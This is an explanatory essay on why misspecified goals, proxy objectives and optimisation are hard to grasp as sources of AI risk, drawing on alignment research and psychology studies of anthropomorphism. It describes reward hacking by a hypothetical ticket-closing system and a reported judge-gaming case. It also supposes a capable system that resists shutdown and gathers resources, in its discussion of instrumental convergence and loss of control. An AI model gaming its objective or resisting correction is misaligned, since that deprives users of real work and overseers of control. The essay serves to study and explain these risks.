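# Why misspecified goals and optimisation are hard to grasp as sources of AI risk

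## The basic ideas: optimisation, proxy objectives and misspecified goals

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence (AI) systems can cause harm and how people can prevent it. Part of the field, AI alignment research, studies the goals that AI systems end up pursuing and how these can differ from what the designers wanted. Some researchers argue that a capable enough system with a wrong goal could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. Many people hear this argument and remain unmoved. One explanation is that it relies on abstract ideas for which people have no ready intuitions, whereas anyone can picture a nuclear explosion.

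### A system that closes tickets

Suppose a software company gets several hundred requests for help a day. Each request opens a ticket, which stays open until someone marks it closed. The company trains an AI system to answer the requests and scores it by the number of tickets it closes.

At first the score and the service improve together. Some of the system's early replies explain the fix, some ask for details, and some are muddled. Training makes the kinds of reply that led to closed tickets more frequent, and clear explanations do close tickets. But a few early replies end with a line like "We'll assume this has solved your problem" and close the ticket immediately. Each of these takes seconds and earns full credit, so training makes them more frequent too, and they eventually replace the other kinds. After a month the system closes three times as many tickets as before, but fewer customers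 have working software.

The training here is an optimisation process, a process that searches among possibilities and keeps those that score higher on some measure, called its objective. The possibilities are the different ways of answering a customer, and the objective is the number of closed tickets. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) likewise describes machine learning in general as a search for a function that performs well on a training objective.

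An optimisation process does not need a mind, or even any learning. In best-of-n, a program draws n answers from a model, scores each one and returns the one with the highest score. If the scoring has a flaw, a larger n makes it more likely that at least one answer will benefit from it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that nothing in such a process has to represent the flaw, because keeping the high-scoring answers is enough. Likewise, no part of the system in the ticket example had to form the idea of cheating.

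The company wants solved problems, but it cannot observe those directly, so it counts closures instead. Closures are its proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Developers of large AI models are in the same position because people's real preferences are expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe (*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, 2026). Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, point to mathematics as one exception, since a sound proof checker tests for exactly what people want, a valid proof. Driving is more typical. Nobody knows how to write "drive safely and comfortably" as a formula, so a natural proxy is how well a model imitates human drivers. A model can then raise its average score by predicting more exactly where people drift on a wide, empty road, while getting worse at rare hazards that barely affect the average.

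Goal misspecification means giving a system an objective that differs from what its designers want, as the company did when it chose to count closures. Reward hacking is behaviour that exploits this fault to score well on the proxy objective while defeating its purpose, as the system's quick closures do. An objective can also be wrong without being exploitable. If the company could count solved problems but its counter added ten to every day's total, the figure would be wrong, but it would still rank every way of answering correctly.

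Wahi writes $J$ for the average true quality of a system's work and $\hat{J}$ for the average score it receives. If a round of optimisation raises $\hat{J}$ but lowers $J$, the process has gone too far. Reward hacking can also raise the score while quality stays the same. Wahi reports such a case from a working system that looked for defects and explained its findings to an AI judge. After a revision of the system's instructions, which adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at finding defects did not change. This is a single case reported by the person who studied it, but it is similar to the ticket story.

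The general pattern is older than AI. According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people use it as a target.

### When the objective is right and the goal is still wrong

Suppose the company corrects its objective. It now waits a week and gives credit only if the customer's software works, and its check never errs. In the training data, customers wrote "thank you" when, and only when, their problem was solved, so a system that steered conversations towards thanks would have earned full marks. The company then starts using the system in a country where customers thank anyone who apologises warmly. The system apologises warmly, gets thanked and fixes very little.

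Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system learns, from a correct training signal, a goal that differs from the intended one in new situations. (Saying that a system "has" or "pursues" a goal means that its behaviour reliably brings about some outcome across varied circumstances, and implies nothing about feelings or wishes.) Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, stress that the system still acts competently in the new situation, but towards the wrong goal. The standard demonstration, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* retells, is a video game in which an agent is rewarded for collecting a coin and for nothing else. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and still ran to the end of the level.

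The distinction between misspecification and misgeneralisation matters because they need different fixes. A better objective fixes misspecification but may do nothing for misgeneralisation, which calls for more varied training situations. Making a system more competent does not help by itself either. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans using a model of the world and a separate, biased model of which outcomes are worth achieving. Improving its model of the world can make matters worse, because the system then pursues the wrong goal more effectively.

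In real systems, misgeneralisation and a misspecified objective can be hard to tell apart. *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) describes a language model trained to be helpful, honest and harmless that sometimes gives detailed harmful answers. This looks like misgeneralisation, but if raters tended to reward helpfulness over harmlessness, the harmful answers would have scored well in training, and the fault would lie in the objective.

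### From a wrong goal to a catastrophe

A support desk that closes tickets too fast is a nuisance, but the argument that wrong goals could end in catastrophe needs several more steps, and people can accept some of them and reject others. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out a well-known version as six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), where he also says there are many other ways to worry about AI. The steps below condense his argument to five and include the main disputes.

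1. Developers will become able to build AI systems that make plans, act on them and outdo people at work that confers power, such as research, strategy and persuasion. They will also have strong incentives to do so. *Disputed:* some critics doubt that anyone can build systems powerful enough by 2070, Carlsmith's date.
2. Some of these systems will have goals that differ from those their designers intended, and will look good enough to deploy anyway. *Disputed in part:* critics grant small differences and question large ones.
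3. Some of the systems with wrong goals will seek power over people, because power helps with almost any goal. *Disputed.*
4. People will fail to correct or stop these systems, and the problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost its power. *Disputed.*
5. That outcome would be an existential catastrophe. *Disputed by some philosophers*, for instance on the ground that wiser successors might take our place.

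Step 4 describes loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe loss of humanity's power over its future. Extinction is only one form of existential risk, but Ji and colleagues note that people often confuse the two.

The ticket example helps explain the third step, which sounds the strangest. A much more capable version of the system would compare plans stretching over months and pick whichever closes the most tickets. It would close no tickets after being switched off, and it would close more if it ran on twice as many computers, so it would favour plans that involve resisting shutdown and gathering resources. Most other objectives would favour such plans too, a claim philosophers call the instrumental convergence thesis. According to *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), this thesis is the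 most common reason for expecting a misaligned system to disempower people, although the paper also cites arguments for expecting catastrophe that don't rely on it.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that the rest of the argument follows. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his aims, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He makes a similar point about step 2. A system that valued humans drinking green tea slightly too much would count as misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. The argument requires an error so large that the system's other goals outweigh the disempowerment of humanity.

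Much therefore depends on whether errors in a system's goals matter less or more as systems become more capable. Thorstad expects broader training to make serious misgeneralisation rarer, and he observes that language models already understand what people mean. He asked one, GPT-4o, whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it refused for the right moral reasons. That is some evidence about what models understand, but weaker evidence about what they do under pressure from an objective. The ticket system might close tickets without solving the problems even if it could explain the difference. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, agree that most known reward hacking is benign and that designers can usually patch it, but they worry that competence makes a flawed objective dangerous. In their mathematical model,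 random behaviour is safe, and catastrophe comes only when a highly capable system pursues a fixed objective that scores outcomes.

Experiments have not yet settled the matter. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of properties, such as reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation, that could contribute to loss of control. They judged the evidence overall "weakly plausible", a grade that reflects its quality and direction and is not an estimate of probability. Most of the studies pointed towards the risk but relied on artificial settings, and the systems tested date from mid-2025 or earlier. Uuk and colleagues also warn that a risk with a complicated causal structure may look less well evidenced than a simple one even when the danger is comparable.

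### The claim that intuition fails

The argument is long, and it is also hard to picture. One reason is what *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls Vingean uncertainty. A spectator who knows that the chess computer Deep Blue is playing to win still cannot predict its next move. Similarly, someone may expect a misaligned system to achieve its goal without being able to say how, so people who ask exactly what would happen get a rough outline or a guess.

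Still, the claim that "the ideas resist intuition" is too vague to test unless it is split into three separate statements, any of which could be false while the others are true.

One difficulty is that people misread a process as a person. The argument does not assume that a machine hates us, but anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human thoughts, feelings or motives to things that are not human, would lead a listener to ask why it should. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* states that its scenarios do not depend on malice like a fictional villain's, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua note that optimising an incomplete criterion can produce failures without deliberate deception. The misreading could cause misplaced fear in people who see a villain and misplaced reassurance in people who see none. A related difficulty concerns decentralised processes such as natural selection,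 in which many small interactions produce a pattern that nobody directs.

People may also think that the gap between proxy and goal is easy to close. Almost anyone who hears the ticket story will suggest a fix, such as asking customers whether their problem is solved. This is sensible, but it creates a new proxy, the share of customers who say yes, which a system can raise by pestering people until they click "yes". The hypothesis being tested is that people stop at the first fix.

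The remaining statement is that people misjudge how fast AI capabilities change. Exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by repeated multiplication, would make powerful systems seem further off than they are. Emergent capabilities, which larger AI models have and smaller ones lack or appear to lack, might have the same effect, because someone who judged future systems by present ones would not expect these abilities.

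Even if all three hold, they may not explain why people are unmoved. Some may understand the argument and disagree with it, as Thorstad clearly does, along with others. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on a popular technology podcast. They found that optimists and pessimists about existential risk disagreed mostly about forecasts and about what causes what, and seldom about present facts. Podcast guests are unusually well informed, so the finding shows that informed disagreement exists, but not how much of the public's doubt is of that kind.

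Others may be worried about AI but rank other problems higher. Salience is how high people rank an issue among the problems that matter to them, which is different from whether they say they are worried when asked. A parent can tell a pollster that AI is alarming but vote based on the price of food, and a better explanation of proxy objectives would not change that vote.

### Understanding, belief, concern and action

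These explanations are easy to confuse because "taking AI risk seriously" can mean at least four things: understanding, belief, concern or action. A person understands the idea of a proxy objective if, told that a company pays staff for each ticket they close, they can predict what will happen and say why. They believe the claim about catastrophe if they think the five steps are likely to hold. Concern is how worried they feel, and action is what they do about it, such as voting, donating, changing jobs or drafting a bill.

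Understanding, belief, concern and action can each occur without the others. A critic can understand every step of the argument and believe few of them. Someone who has watched a film about killer robots may be deeply concerned without knowing what an objective is, and a legislator may back a bill on AI because the party asked for it. Studies differ in which of the four they measure. Asking people to explain how a system went wrong tests their understanding, asking for a probability records belief, and a scale from "not at all worried" to "very worried" records concern. Questions about support for regulation come closer to measuring action, but saying yes to a pollster commits the respondent to nothing. A message that makes readers more worried may have taught them nothing about optimisation, and a poll that finds little worry cannot show that the public has missed the idea.

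## Why people look for a mind behind an optimisation process

Suppose the manager of the software company finds out that the support system has been closing tickets without solving anyone's problem. The behaviour looks purposeful because the system kept sending customers whichever reply closed the ticket soonest. The manager may then infer a motive and decide that the system is lazy or has learned to lie. From there, the manager would naturally judge how dangerous the system could become by its character, asking whether it means harm and whether it is conscious enough to intend anything.

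The system closes tickets early because replies of that kind scored well in training, and it would carry on whether it felt contempt for the customers, affection or nothing. Looking for a motive would make sense with an employee, who would have some reason for closing tickets early. A manager who knew that reason could guess what the employee would do next.

The argument about misspecified goals does not assume that a dangerous system needs bad intentions. People who judge the danger by motives do assume this, and it can mislead them in opposite directions. Some think a program must be safe because it cannot want anything. It is reasonable to doubt that a program has feelings, but that does not show that it is safe. Others think an AI would have to turn evil to be dangerous, which leads some of them to fear a hateful machine and others to dismiss the subject as a film plot.

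Researchers have plenty of evidence that people see agents and purposes where there are none, but much less evidence that this habit shapes what they think about AI risk.

### Moving shapes and chess programs

In a classic experiment, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people an animation of moving triangles and circles. Viewers described a social scene with pursuit, conflict, fear and escape, according to a review by Freire, Nahon and colleagues, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). Presumably no viewer believed that a triangle can be frightened. People can see something as an agent without believing it is one, so they may still see a machine as an agent even when they know it is a machine.

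Justin Barrett, who studies the psychology of religion, offers an evolutionary explanation. Mistaking a predator for a bush moving in the wind can be fatal, while the opposite mistake does little harm, so evolution would have favoured people who tend to see agents where there are none. This is plausible, but the animation experiment doesn't test it.

Language strengthens the impression of a mind. In the 1960s, some users of ELIZA, a simple chatbot, credited it with understanding and empathy because of shallow verbal cues. Modern language models can write long, varied and relevant text, which only people could do until recently. Grammar may also contribute, because a sentence such as "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" makes the program the subject of "says", where we would normally name a person.

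Treating a machine as an agent is sometimes reasonable, however. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. Someone who takes the physical stance works out the causes inside it, as an engineer might trace the currents in a chip. Someone who takes the design stance asks what it is for and assumes that it works, so they expect an alarm clock set for seven to ring at seven. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats it as if it had beliefs and goals, and predicts that it will do whatever makes sense given those. Dennett's example is a chess program. Tracing its circuits would be hopeless in practice, but anyone who supposes that it "wants" to protect its queen can often guess its next move, without taking a view on what the program really is.

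People make a mistake when they go from "it behaves as if it wants to win" to "it has a mind like mine", or when they decide that it has no such mind and also reject the prediction about its behaviour. Psychologists who study how people perceive minds often separate agency, which covers abilities such as planning and self-control, from experience, which covers pain, hunger and consciousness. Freire and colleagues point out that crediting a system with agency does not imply that it feels anything. They also cite a survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance that AI systems with subjective experience existed in 2024 at 1%. Someone can agree with that estimate and still need to know what a system will do. That is a question about agency, so replying that the system "is only a program" does not answer it, because the reply is about experience.

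### Purposes in rocks

People also find purposes in things that do not move. Psychologists call an explanation teleological when it explains something by its purpose. Such explanations suit clocks, and most biologists accept them for eyes, but educated adults do not usually apply them to rocks.

Children often explain the features of natural objects by a purpose. In *Why Are Rocks Pointy?*, Kelemen (1999) showed 48 American schoolchildren and 16 university students pictures of unfamiliar prehistoric animals and of natural objects such as a pointy rock and a still pond. She asked why each had a certain feature and offered two answers, one of which gave a purpose, though participants could also give their own. For example, the rocks were pointy either because bits of stuff had piled up over a long time or so that animals wouldn't sit on them and smash them. For the non-living objects, first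 graders (aged about seven) chose the purpose on 71% of trials, second graders on 75%, fourth graders on 57% and the adults on 11%.

Kelemen then tried to steer a new group of children away from purpose-based explanations. Before the questions, an experimenter used pictures to explain how the sun's heat, rising vapour and cooling droplets produce a cloud, without mentioning any purpose, and asked the children to think like scientists. Only the fourth graders showed any shift. Each grade had just 16 children, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between children and adults is too large for that to matter.

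Western religion does not seem to be the only cause. Schachner, Kelemen and Zhu found the same bias among schoolchildren in China, where it also weakened from first to fourth grade. Growing up alone does not seem to remove the bias. In *Developmental Continuity in Teleo-Functional Explanation*, Casler and Kelemen (2008) found that Romani adults in Romania without schooling gave more purpose-based answers about non-living nature than those who had been to school. Education therefore appears to matter more than age, although the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

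Educated adults return to the habit of explaining nature by purpose when they have to hurry. Kelemen and Rosset (2009), in *The human function compunction*, asked undergraduates to judge explanations as good or bad, some at high speed, some at moderate speed and some with no time limit. The hurried students accepted more unscientific explanations, such as "the sun radiates heat because warmth nurtures life". *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies* (2013) reports a similar test on physical scientists at top-ranked American universities. The scientists accepted fewer false explanations of this kind overall than undergraduates or other adults their age, but they too accepted more under time pressure. A second experiment found no difference between the scientists and humanities scholars.

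Many years of education reduced purpose-based errors, but a career in physical science gave no measurable advantage over one in the humanities, and people in both fields made more of these errors when rushed. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes education as masking a belief that people still hold.

Hurried scientists accept more statements that give natural things a purpose, but this does not establish that they implicitly believe those statements. Psychologists usually argue that people under time pressure cannot reflect, so any extra statements they accept must reveal their implicit beliefs. In *Does speeded decision-making reveal tacit teleological tendencies?*, Roberts, Handley and Polito examine whether this inference holds. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, since the hurried scientists stayed accurate on control statements. But people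 associate the sun with warmth and life, so a hurried reader might accept a sentence that connects them without believing, even implicitly, that the sun has a purpose.

*Means to an end* links the tendency to see purposes in objects such as rocks to the tendency to see intention behind events. It proposes that people assume by default that outcomes were intended, which would explain why young children and distracted adults tend to judge an act by its result. In one of its two studies, participants did an exercise that openly presented them with purpose-based explanations. Unexpectedly, they then accepted fewer false purposes and made fewer moral judgements based on results, perhaps because the exercise provoked them to argue against such explanations. If people do have this default, hearing that an AI system caused a disaster would be enough to make them look for an intention behind it. This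 application to AI is a guess, because the studies concerned moral judgement in general.

Unlike rocks, AI systems are made for a purpose, so even an unbiased adult would reasonably ask what the support system is for, just as they would ask what a clock is for. The company intended it to help customers, but what it does depends on which replies training favoured, so the intended purpose is a poor guide to its behaviour. Purpose-based thinking misleads people here even though it involves no superstition.

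### Natural selection as an analogy

Natural selection is a closer comparison, since it is an optimisation process that nobody designed. Suppose a doctor treats an infection with an antibiotic, and a few of the bacteria happen to carry a protective mutation. They survive and multiply while the others die. Soon most of the population is resistant, though no bacterium tried to become resistant. In the ticket example, the replies correspond to the bacteria, and credit for a closed ticket corresponds to survival.

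People often describe an optimisation process as if somebody were in charge of it. *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic* uses the spread of the coronavirus as its example. One can say that the virus spread because too few people kept their distance or wore masks, or that it spread so that it could replicate and survive. The second explanation treats a future benefit as the cause of a present event.

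The cognitive scientist Michelene Chi has argued that students make this kind of mistake because they have a ready pattern for directed processes, in which an actor takes steps towards an end, but lack one for decentralised processes. They therefore fit phenomena such as diffusion into the pattern they have. The psychologist Andrew Shtulman has described how many people misunderstand natural selection by picturing a species changing as a whole, with each member gradually becoming what it needs to be. That picture leaves out the differences between individuals, which selection requires. Someone making the corresponding mistake about AI would imagine that the support system noticed a need to close tickets and adapted to it, when in fact training kept some replies and dropped others.

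*The Biology and Evolution of the Three Psychological Tendencies to Anthropomorphize Biology*, a review, reports the claim that people who have found a persuasive purpose for something become reluctant to settle for a mechanical explanation. It adds that this need not impair the reasoning of experts on evolution.

People who write about AI alignment often use natural selection as an analogy, partly because it separates a process from its products. Natural selection has no aims, but it produced human beings, who have many. Human aims also differ from what selection favoured, which was leaving more descendants. For example, people use contraception to have sex without having children. Likewise, a mindless training process could produce a system that has goals, and those goals could differ from the training objective. The analogy is a good reply to the argument that a trained system cannot have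 goals because "training is just mathematics".

The analogy is much less useful for judging how likely a catastrophe is. Developers choose the objective, test the results and can retrain the system, and none of that happens in evolution. Training also usually works by calculating which small changes to a model would improve its score, whereas evolution depends on helpful mutations arising by chance. Someone could understand natural selection perfectly and still think, as Thorstad does, that broader training will make serious errors rarer.

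It is also uncertain whether people misread natural selection and AI for the same reason, and none of the experiments in this section tested that. Researchers could test it by teaching half of the participants how selection works without aims, then asking all of them what the support system would do in a country where customers thank anyone who apologises. If the lesson improved their predictions, the two misunderstandings would probably have a common source. The lesson might well not help, because mistakes about AI could have quite different origins from mistakes about bacteria. AI systems have designers and hold conversations, and most people have seen several films about them.

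### How people describe AI

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked Americans for the best metaphor for how AI works. They collected 11,790 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024 and sorted most of them into 20 groups, first with software and then by their own judgement. The most common comparisons were to a tool (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%) and a robot (8%).

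Cheng and colleagues measured how human-like each metaphor was by using a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". For example, "AI is a teacher" counts as human-like because "he is a teacher" is much more probable than "it is a teacher". The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% over the period. Warmth, which another program estimated from the meanings of the words, rose by 41%, while competence fell by 8%. Comparisons with teachers, friends and assistants became more common, while those with computers and search engines became rarer.

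These figures need some care, because someone who compares AI to a teacher may only mean that it answers questions. Even so, they show that when people see a mind in AI, it is usually a friendly one. Only 57 answers, or 0.5%, compared AI to a thief, and that was the only group whose average warmth was negative. Fear of an evil machine may be common, but it is not what comes to mind when someone asks how AI works. The question was about AI as it was then, though, and people might have answered differently if it had mentioned the future.

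None of the 20 groups describes an optimisation process. The nearest thing is one person's comparison of AI to training a dog, where the trainer rewards good behaviour and the dog learns. About 4% of answers mentioned genies, wizards or fortune-tellers. In discussions of AI safety, a genie that grants a wish too literally is a standard example of a misspecified goal, but Cheng and colleagues found that their participants were mostly thinking of the genie's apparently magical abilities.

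People who work with AI disagree about what it is. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) combined 57 interviews with AI professionals, conducted in 2021 and 2023, with a computer analysis of about 370,000 newspaper articles and 1.4 million Twitter posts. One of the main debates it identified is whether AI is a tool or something more like a coworker. Other researchers have proposed finer distinctions, such as rating the machine's autonomy separately from the human's involvement, but in the interviews and texts these tended to merge into a single scale from tool to coworker.

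The support system has no obvious place on that scale. Unlike a hammer, it pursues an outcome persistently, but it need not have the inner life that people associate with a colleague. An interviewee called Paul, who had served on an AI ethics committee at a large international organisation, placed AI firmly at the tool end. He said that AI "can't be an agent of evil when it's just doing as it was told", and that the bad guy is whoever gave the order. This is a reasonable view about blame, but it doesn't cover dangers like the one in the ticket story, where nobody is a bad guy.

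Another interviewee, Raymond, wanted AI systems to be able to refuse orders, because an obedient machine would let a malicious person do enormous damage. He and Paul disagreed about much, but both thought the danger came from someone's intentions. The interviewees were professionals whom Anthis and colleagues recruited through LinkedIn, and a handful of quotations cannot show how common this pattern is, even within the industry.

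### What happens when the description changes

If seeing a mind in AI distorts people's judgement, describing AI differently should change their opinions. Two experiments are relevant to this prediction, and their results seem at first to conflict.

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 470 American adults to watch one of three short videos about language models or no video. The videos shared a narrator and an account of how the models learn from data. One presented the models as machines and explained how they generate text, another as tools and described their uses, and the third as potential companions with intentions of their own. Everyone then rated how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired.

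People who had watched the five-minute companion video rated language models as having more of a mind than the other groups did. Neither the tool video nor the machine video, which explained how the models work, changed these ratings, although both influenced other attitudes, such as trust. Chen and colleagues got the same result from 604 people nine months later. They also found that the machine video made viewers less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves.

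The videos made different claims about what language models are, whereas Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, changed only the wording. They gave 718 Americans seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or recommendation systems, which suggest what to buy or watch. Some participants read a version that described the systems in human terms, and the rest read a version that didn't. For example, one version said that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other said that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions on who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people could lose control of it, whether it will replace human workers, how well safety testing works and whether AI is good for society.

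Hou and colleagues analysed the answers with Bayes factors. A factor of 4 in favour of no effect means the results would be four times as probable if the wording made no difference as if it did. When they pooled the data for both technologies, 12 of the 13 measures favoured no effect, and the remaining one, about the competence of AI teachers, was inconclusive.

People can change their views of AI in one sitting, so the short exposure alone doesn't explain this result. When Hou and colleagues had a further 97 people read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI, their view of AI's effect on society became clearly more negative, and they lost confidence in safety testing. The articles' claims therefore mattered more than whether the models were said to "think" or "exhibit patterns", which made little or no difference. This counts against the popular worry that human-like vocabulary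 by itself misleads the public about AI, at least over an hour, though Hou and colleagues add that small effects could build up over years of exposure.

The result for loss of control, which matters most here, is less firm. The pooled answers favoured no effect, but the clear evidence for this came from people who read about recommendation systems, and few can have imagined losing control of the world to one of those. The answers from people who read about language models were inconclusive on their own. Even the articles about catastrophe produced no clear change on this measure. Participants also saw different statements about control before and after reading, always in the same order, which could have obscured a real shift.

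The experiment measured what readers thought about AI's effects and risks, not whether they saw a mind in it. Many of them had probably used a chatbot and formed an impression of it long before the study, and swapping "think" for "mechanisms" might not change that impression. The results of Hou and colleagues are therefore compatible with those of Chen and colleagues. They are also compatible with the idea that people judge AI by its motives, but they do not support it. To support it, researchers would have to change how much of a mind people see in a system and show that this changes how dangerous they judge it to be.

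Hou and colleagues also asked participants to describe a conversation between a person and a chatbot in their own words. They found weak evidence that people used more human-like language after reading about catastrophe. They call it "strong evidence", but the Bayes factor they report is 2.671, and elsewhere in the same analysis they call a factor of 2.893 weak. The result is still worth following up because, if the effect is real, frightening articles would encourage the misreading that makes them hard to understand.

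### When agent language predicts well

Some apparent anthropomorphism is a good way to predict behaviour. Someone trying to work out whether a more capable support system would resist being switched off will learn far more from "it wants to close tickets" than from a description of its circuits. The argument that AI could cause a catastrophe also depends on this approach, known as the intentional stance, when it infers from a system's goals that the system would seek power. Researchers who reason this way can hardly tell the public never to say that a machine wants something.

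But the stance predicts behaviour reliably only if people attribute the right goal. In the video game with the coin, "it wants the coin" and "it wants to reach the end" predicted the same behaviour throughout training. Most spectators would have wrongly chosen the coin, because that was the goal the designers intended and what a person would have wanted.

People who attribute a goal to an AI system may also assume that it has the rest of human psychology. An employee who wants to close tickets is also restrained by tiredness, shame and fear of prison. Whether an AI system has similar restraints depends on its training, and we can't infer from human nature either that it has them or that it lacks them.

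Some systems may not have a single set of goals. Ryan, a researcher at a leading AI laboratory whom Anthis and colleagues interviewed in 2023, described AI models as a "cacophony" of millions of personalities that probably have no overarching goal. Freire and colleagues note that language models can answer from several incompatible moral viewpoints, and that small changes in a question can alter the values they express. If this is right, the intentional stance should work better for a system that developers have trained heavily on a single score than for a general chatbot, and forecasts that work for one may not apply to the other.

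Freire and colleagues suggest the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues specified goals with some autonomy but has no human-like motives. The term fills the gap between "tool" and "coworker" and would suit the support system fairly well. However, their definition also says that the system's objectives remain grounded in human design. The agent that ran past the coin is a counterexample, so this part of the definition could reassure people too much.

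A more modest approach is to keep the word "wants" and check what people are using it to claim. "The system wants closed tickets" can be restated as a prediction that, across many kinds of customer, the system will choose whichever reply closes the ticket, which anyone can test by watching it. "The system resents its customers" and "it doesn't really want anything" predict nothing further about its replies, so the second statement should not reassure anyone.

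## Why the gap between a proxy and the real goal looks easy to close

A manager who has stopped looking for a motive in the support system may still think it only needs a clearer instruction. The company wanted problems solved but counted closed tickets, so now it should tell the system to solve problems. That would work with an employee, who would hardly need telling. Anyone who hears "get these tickets closed by Friday" already knows, without anyone in the office saying so, that the customers' software has to work afterwards, that driving customers away with insults doesn't count, and that missing Friday is better than losing a big client.

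Contracts also depend on things that nobody writes down. Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what should happen in every situation, and most contracts are incomplete. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) lists the usual reasons: covering every case is impossible or too expensive, some terms would cost too much to enforce, and some relevant information only arrives later. People sign anyway, partly because a judge with better information can fill the gaps in a dispute. The paper argues that AI designers face a similar problem because they normally cannot write a perfect objective, and that they should therefore plan for a lasting difference between what a system optimises and what people want.

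When training simply keeps the replies that score well, anything the company left out of the score has no influence on which replies are kept. Modern language models can also read written instructions and often interpret them sensibly, but developers still shape their behaviour with scores.

Ordinary experience makes the danger hard to believe, because a proxy usually works well for a while.

### Ten hours at the support desk

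Suppose the support desk has ten hours a day and spends $a$ of them closing tickets and $b$ solving problems. Both have value, since customers also like a prompt answer, and the first hour spent on either achieves more than the tenth. Let the real value of the day's work be $\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$. The company can measure only the first term, so its proxy objective is $\sqrt{a}$.

At first, the desk spends one hour closing, five hours solving and four hours idle. The company then optimises the proxy, and the desk happens to use up its idle hours first.

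| Stage | Closing ($a$) | Solving ($b$) | Proxy | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 5 | 1.00 | 3.24 |
| Idle hours used | 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| Four solving hours taken | 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| All solving hours taken | 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

At first, real value rises by more than a third. A manager watching this would conclude that closures are a good measure, and would be right up to that point. After that, every extra hour spent closing must be taken from solving, so real value falls while the proxy keeps rising.

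The fall in real value is also easy to miss. When the desk spends nine hours on closing and one on solving, it still does better than it did at the start. Real value drops below its starting level only when solving time falls below about twenty seconds, so a manager who compared each month with the first would see an improvement almost to the end.

The example is a small case of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), where resources are limited and the proxy omits at least one thing that people value. They prove that if optimisation settles into a final state, everything the proxy omits ends up at its lowest possible level, because any resources still going there could raise the proxy instead. They illustrate this with a content recommendation system that optimises two of the four things people value about it (advertising revenue, the quality of engagement,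 variety and the well-being of the community). Whichever two the designers choose, real value eventually falls below its starting level. Adding a second measure is the natural fix, but it doesn't prevent the loss in this example.

Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that how bad the outcome is depends on the starting point. A theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell guarantees arbitrarily large losses only if one of the omitted things can fall far enough. At the support desk it can't, because nobody can spend less than zero hours on solving problems. If the desk had started with one hour of each activity, even the most one-sided optimisation would have raised real value from 2 to 3.16. Neth adds that the theorem excludes any scale of value with a limit on how bad things can get, which seems too strict. An argument for catastrophe therefore needs the further claim that the objective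 leaves out something that is in good condition now and could get much worse. Human survival would qualify, but many of the things that companies forget to measure would not.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found that optimisation does produce value if the human can revise the proxy at regular intervals as resources shift. So people who say "we'll correct it as we go along" have some theoretical support. But their plan requires someone to notice the loss of value, which the rising proxy hides, and the system to accept the correction.

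### Picking the best of many

A proxy that omits nothing can still fail because it contains errors. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. The familiar wording about measures and targets comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) recount in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. Neither version is enough to estimate how much optimisation a measure can withstand, but some arithmetic gives an idea.

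Suppose the company drafts a set of standard replies, has an automatic judge score each one, and adopts the highest-scoring one. Each score is the reply's true quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 10 replies will have an average score of about 2.18 and an average true quality of about 1.09. With 1,000 replies, those averages rise to about 4.58 and 2.29.

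In both cases, true quality and error vary equally, so on average each contributes half of a high score. In general, quality's share is $\mathrm{Var}(X)/(\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z))$, where $X$ is the quality and $Z$ the error. If the errors varied more, this share would be smaller.

With more optimisation, the reply that scores highest on the proxy falls further short of its score, but its real quality keeps improving. Anyone who had only seen proxies like this one would correctly learn that more optimisation helps, though by less than the rise in the score.

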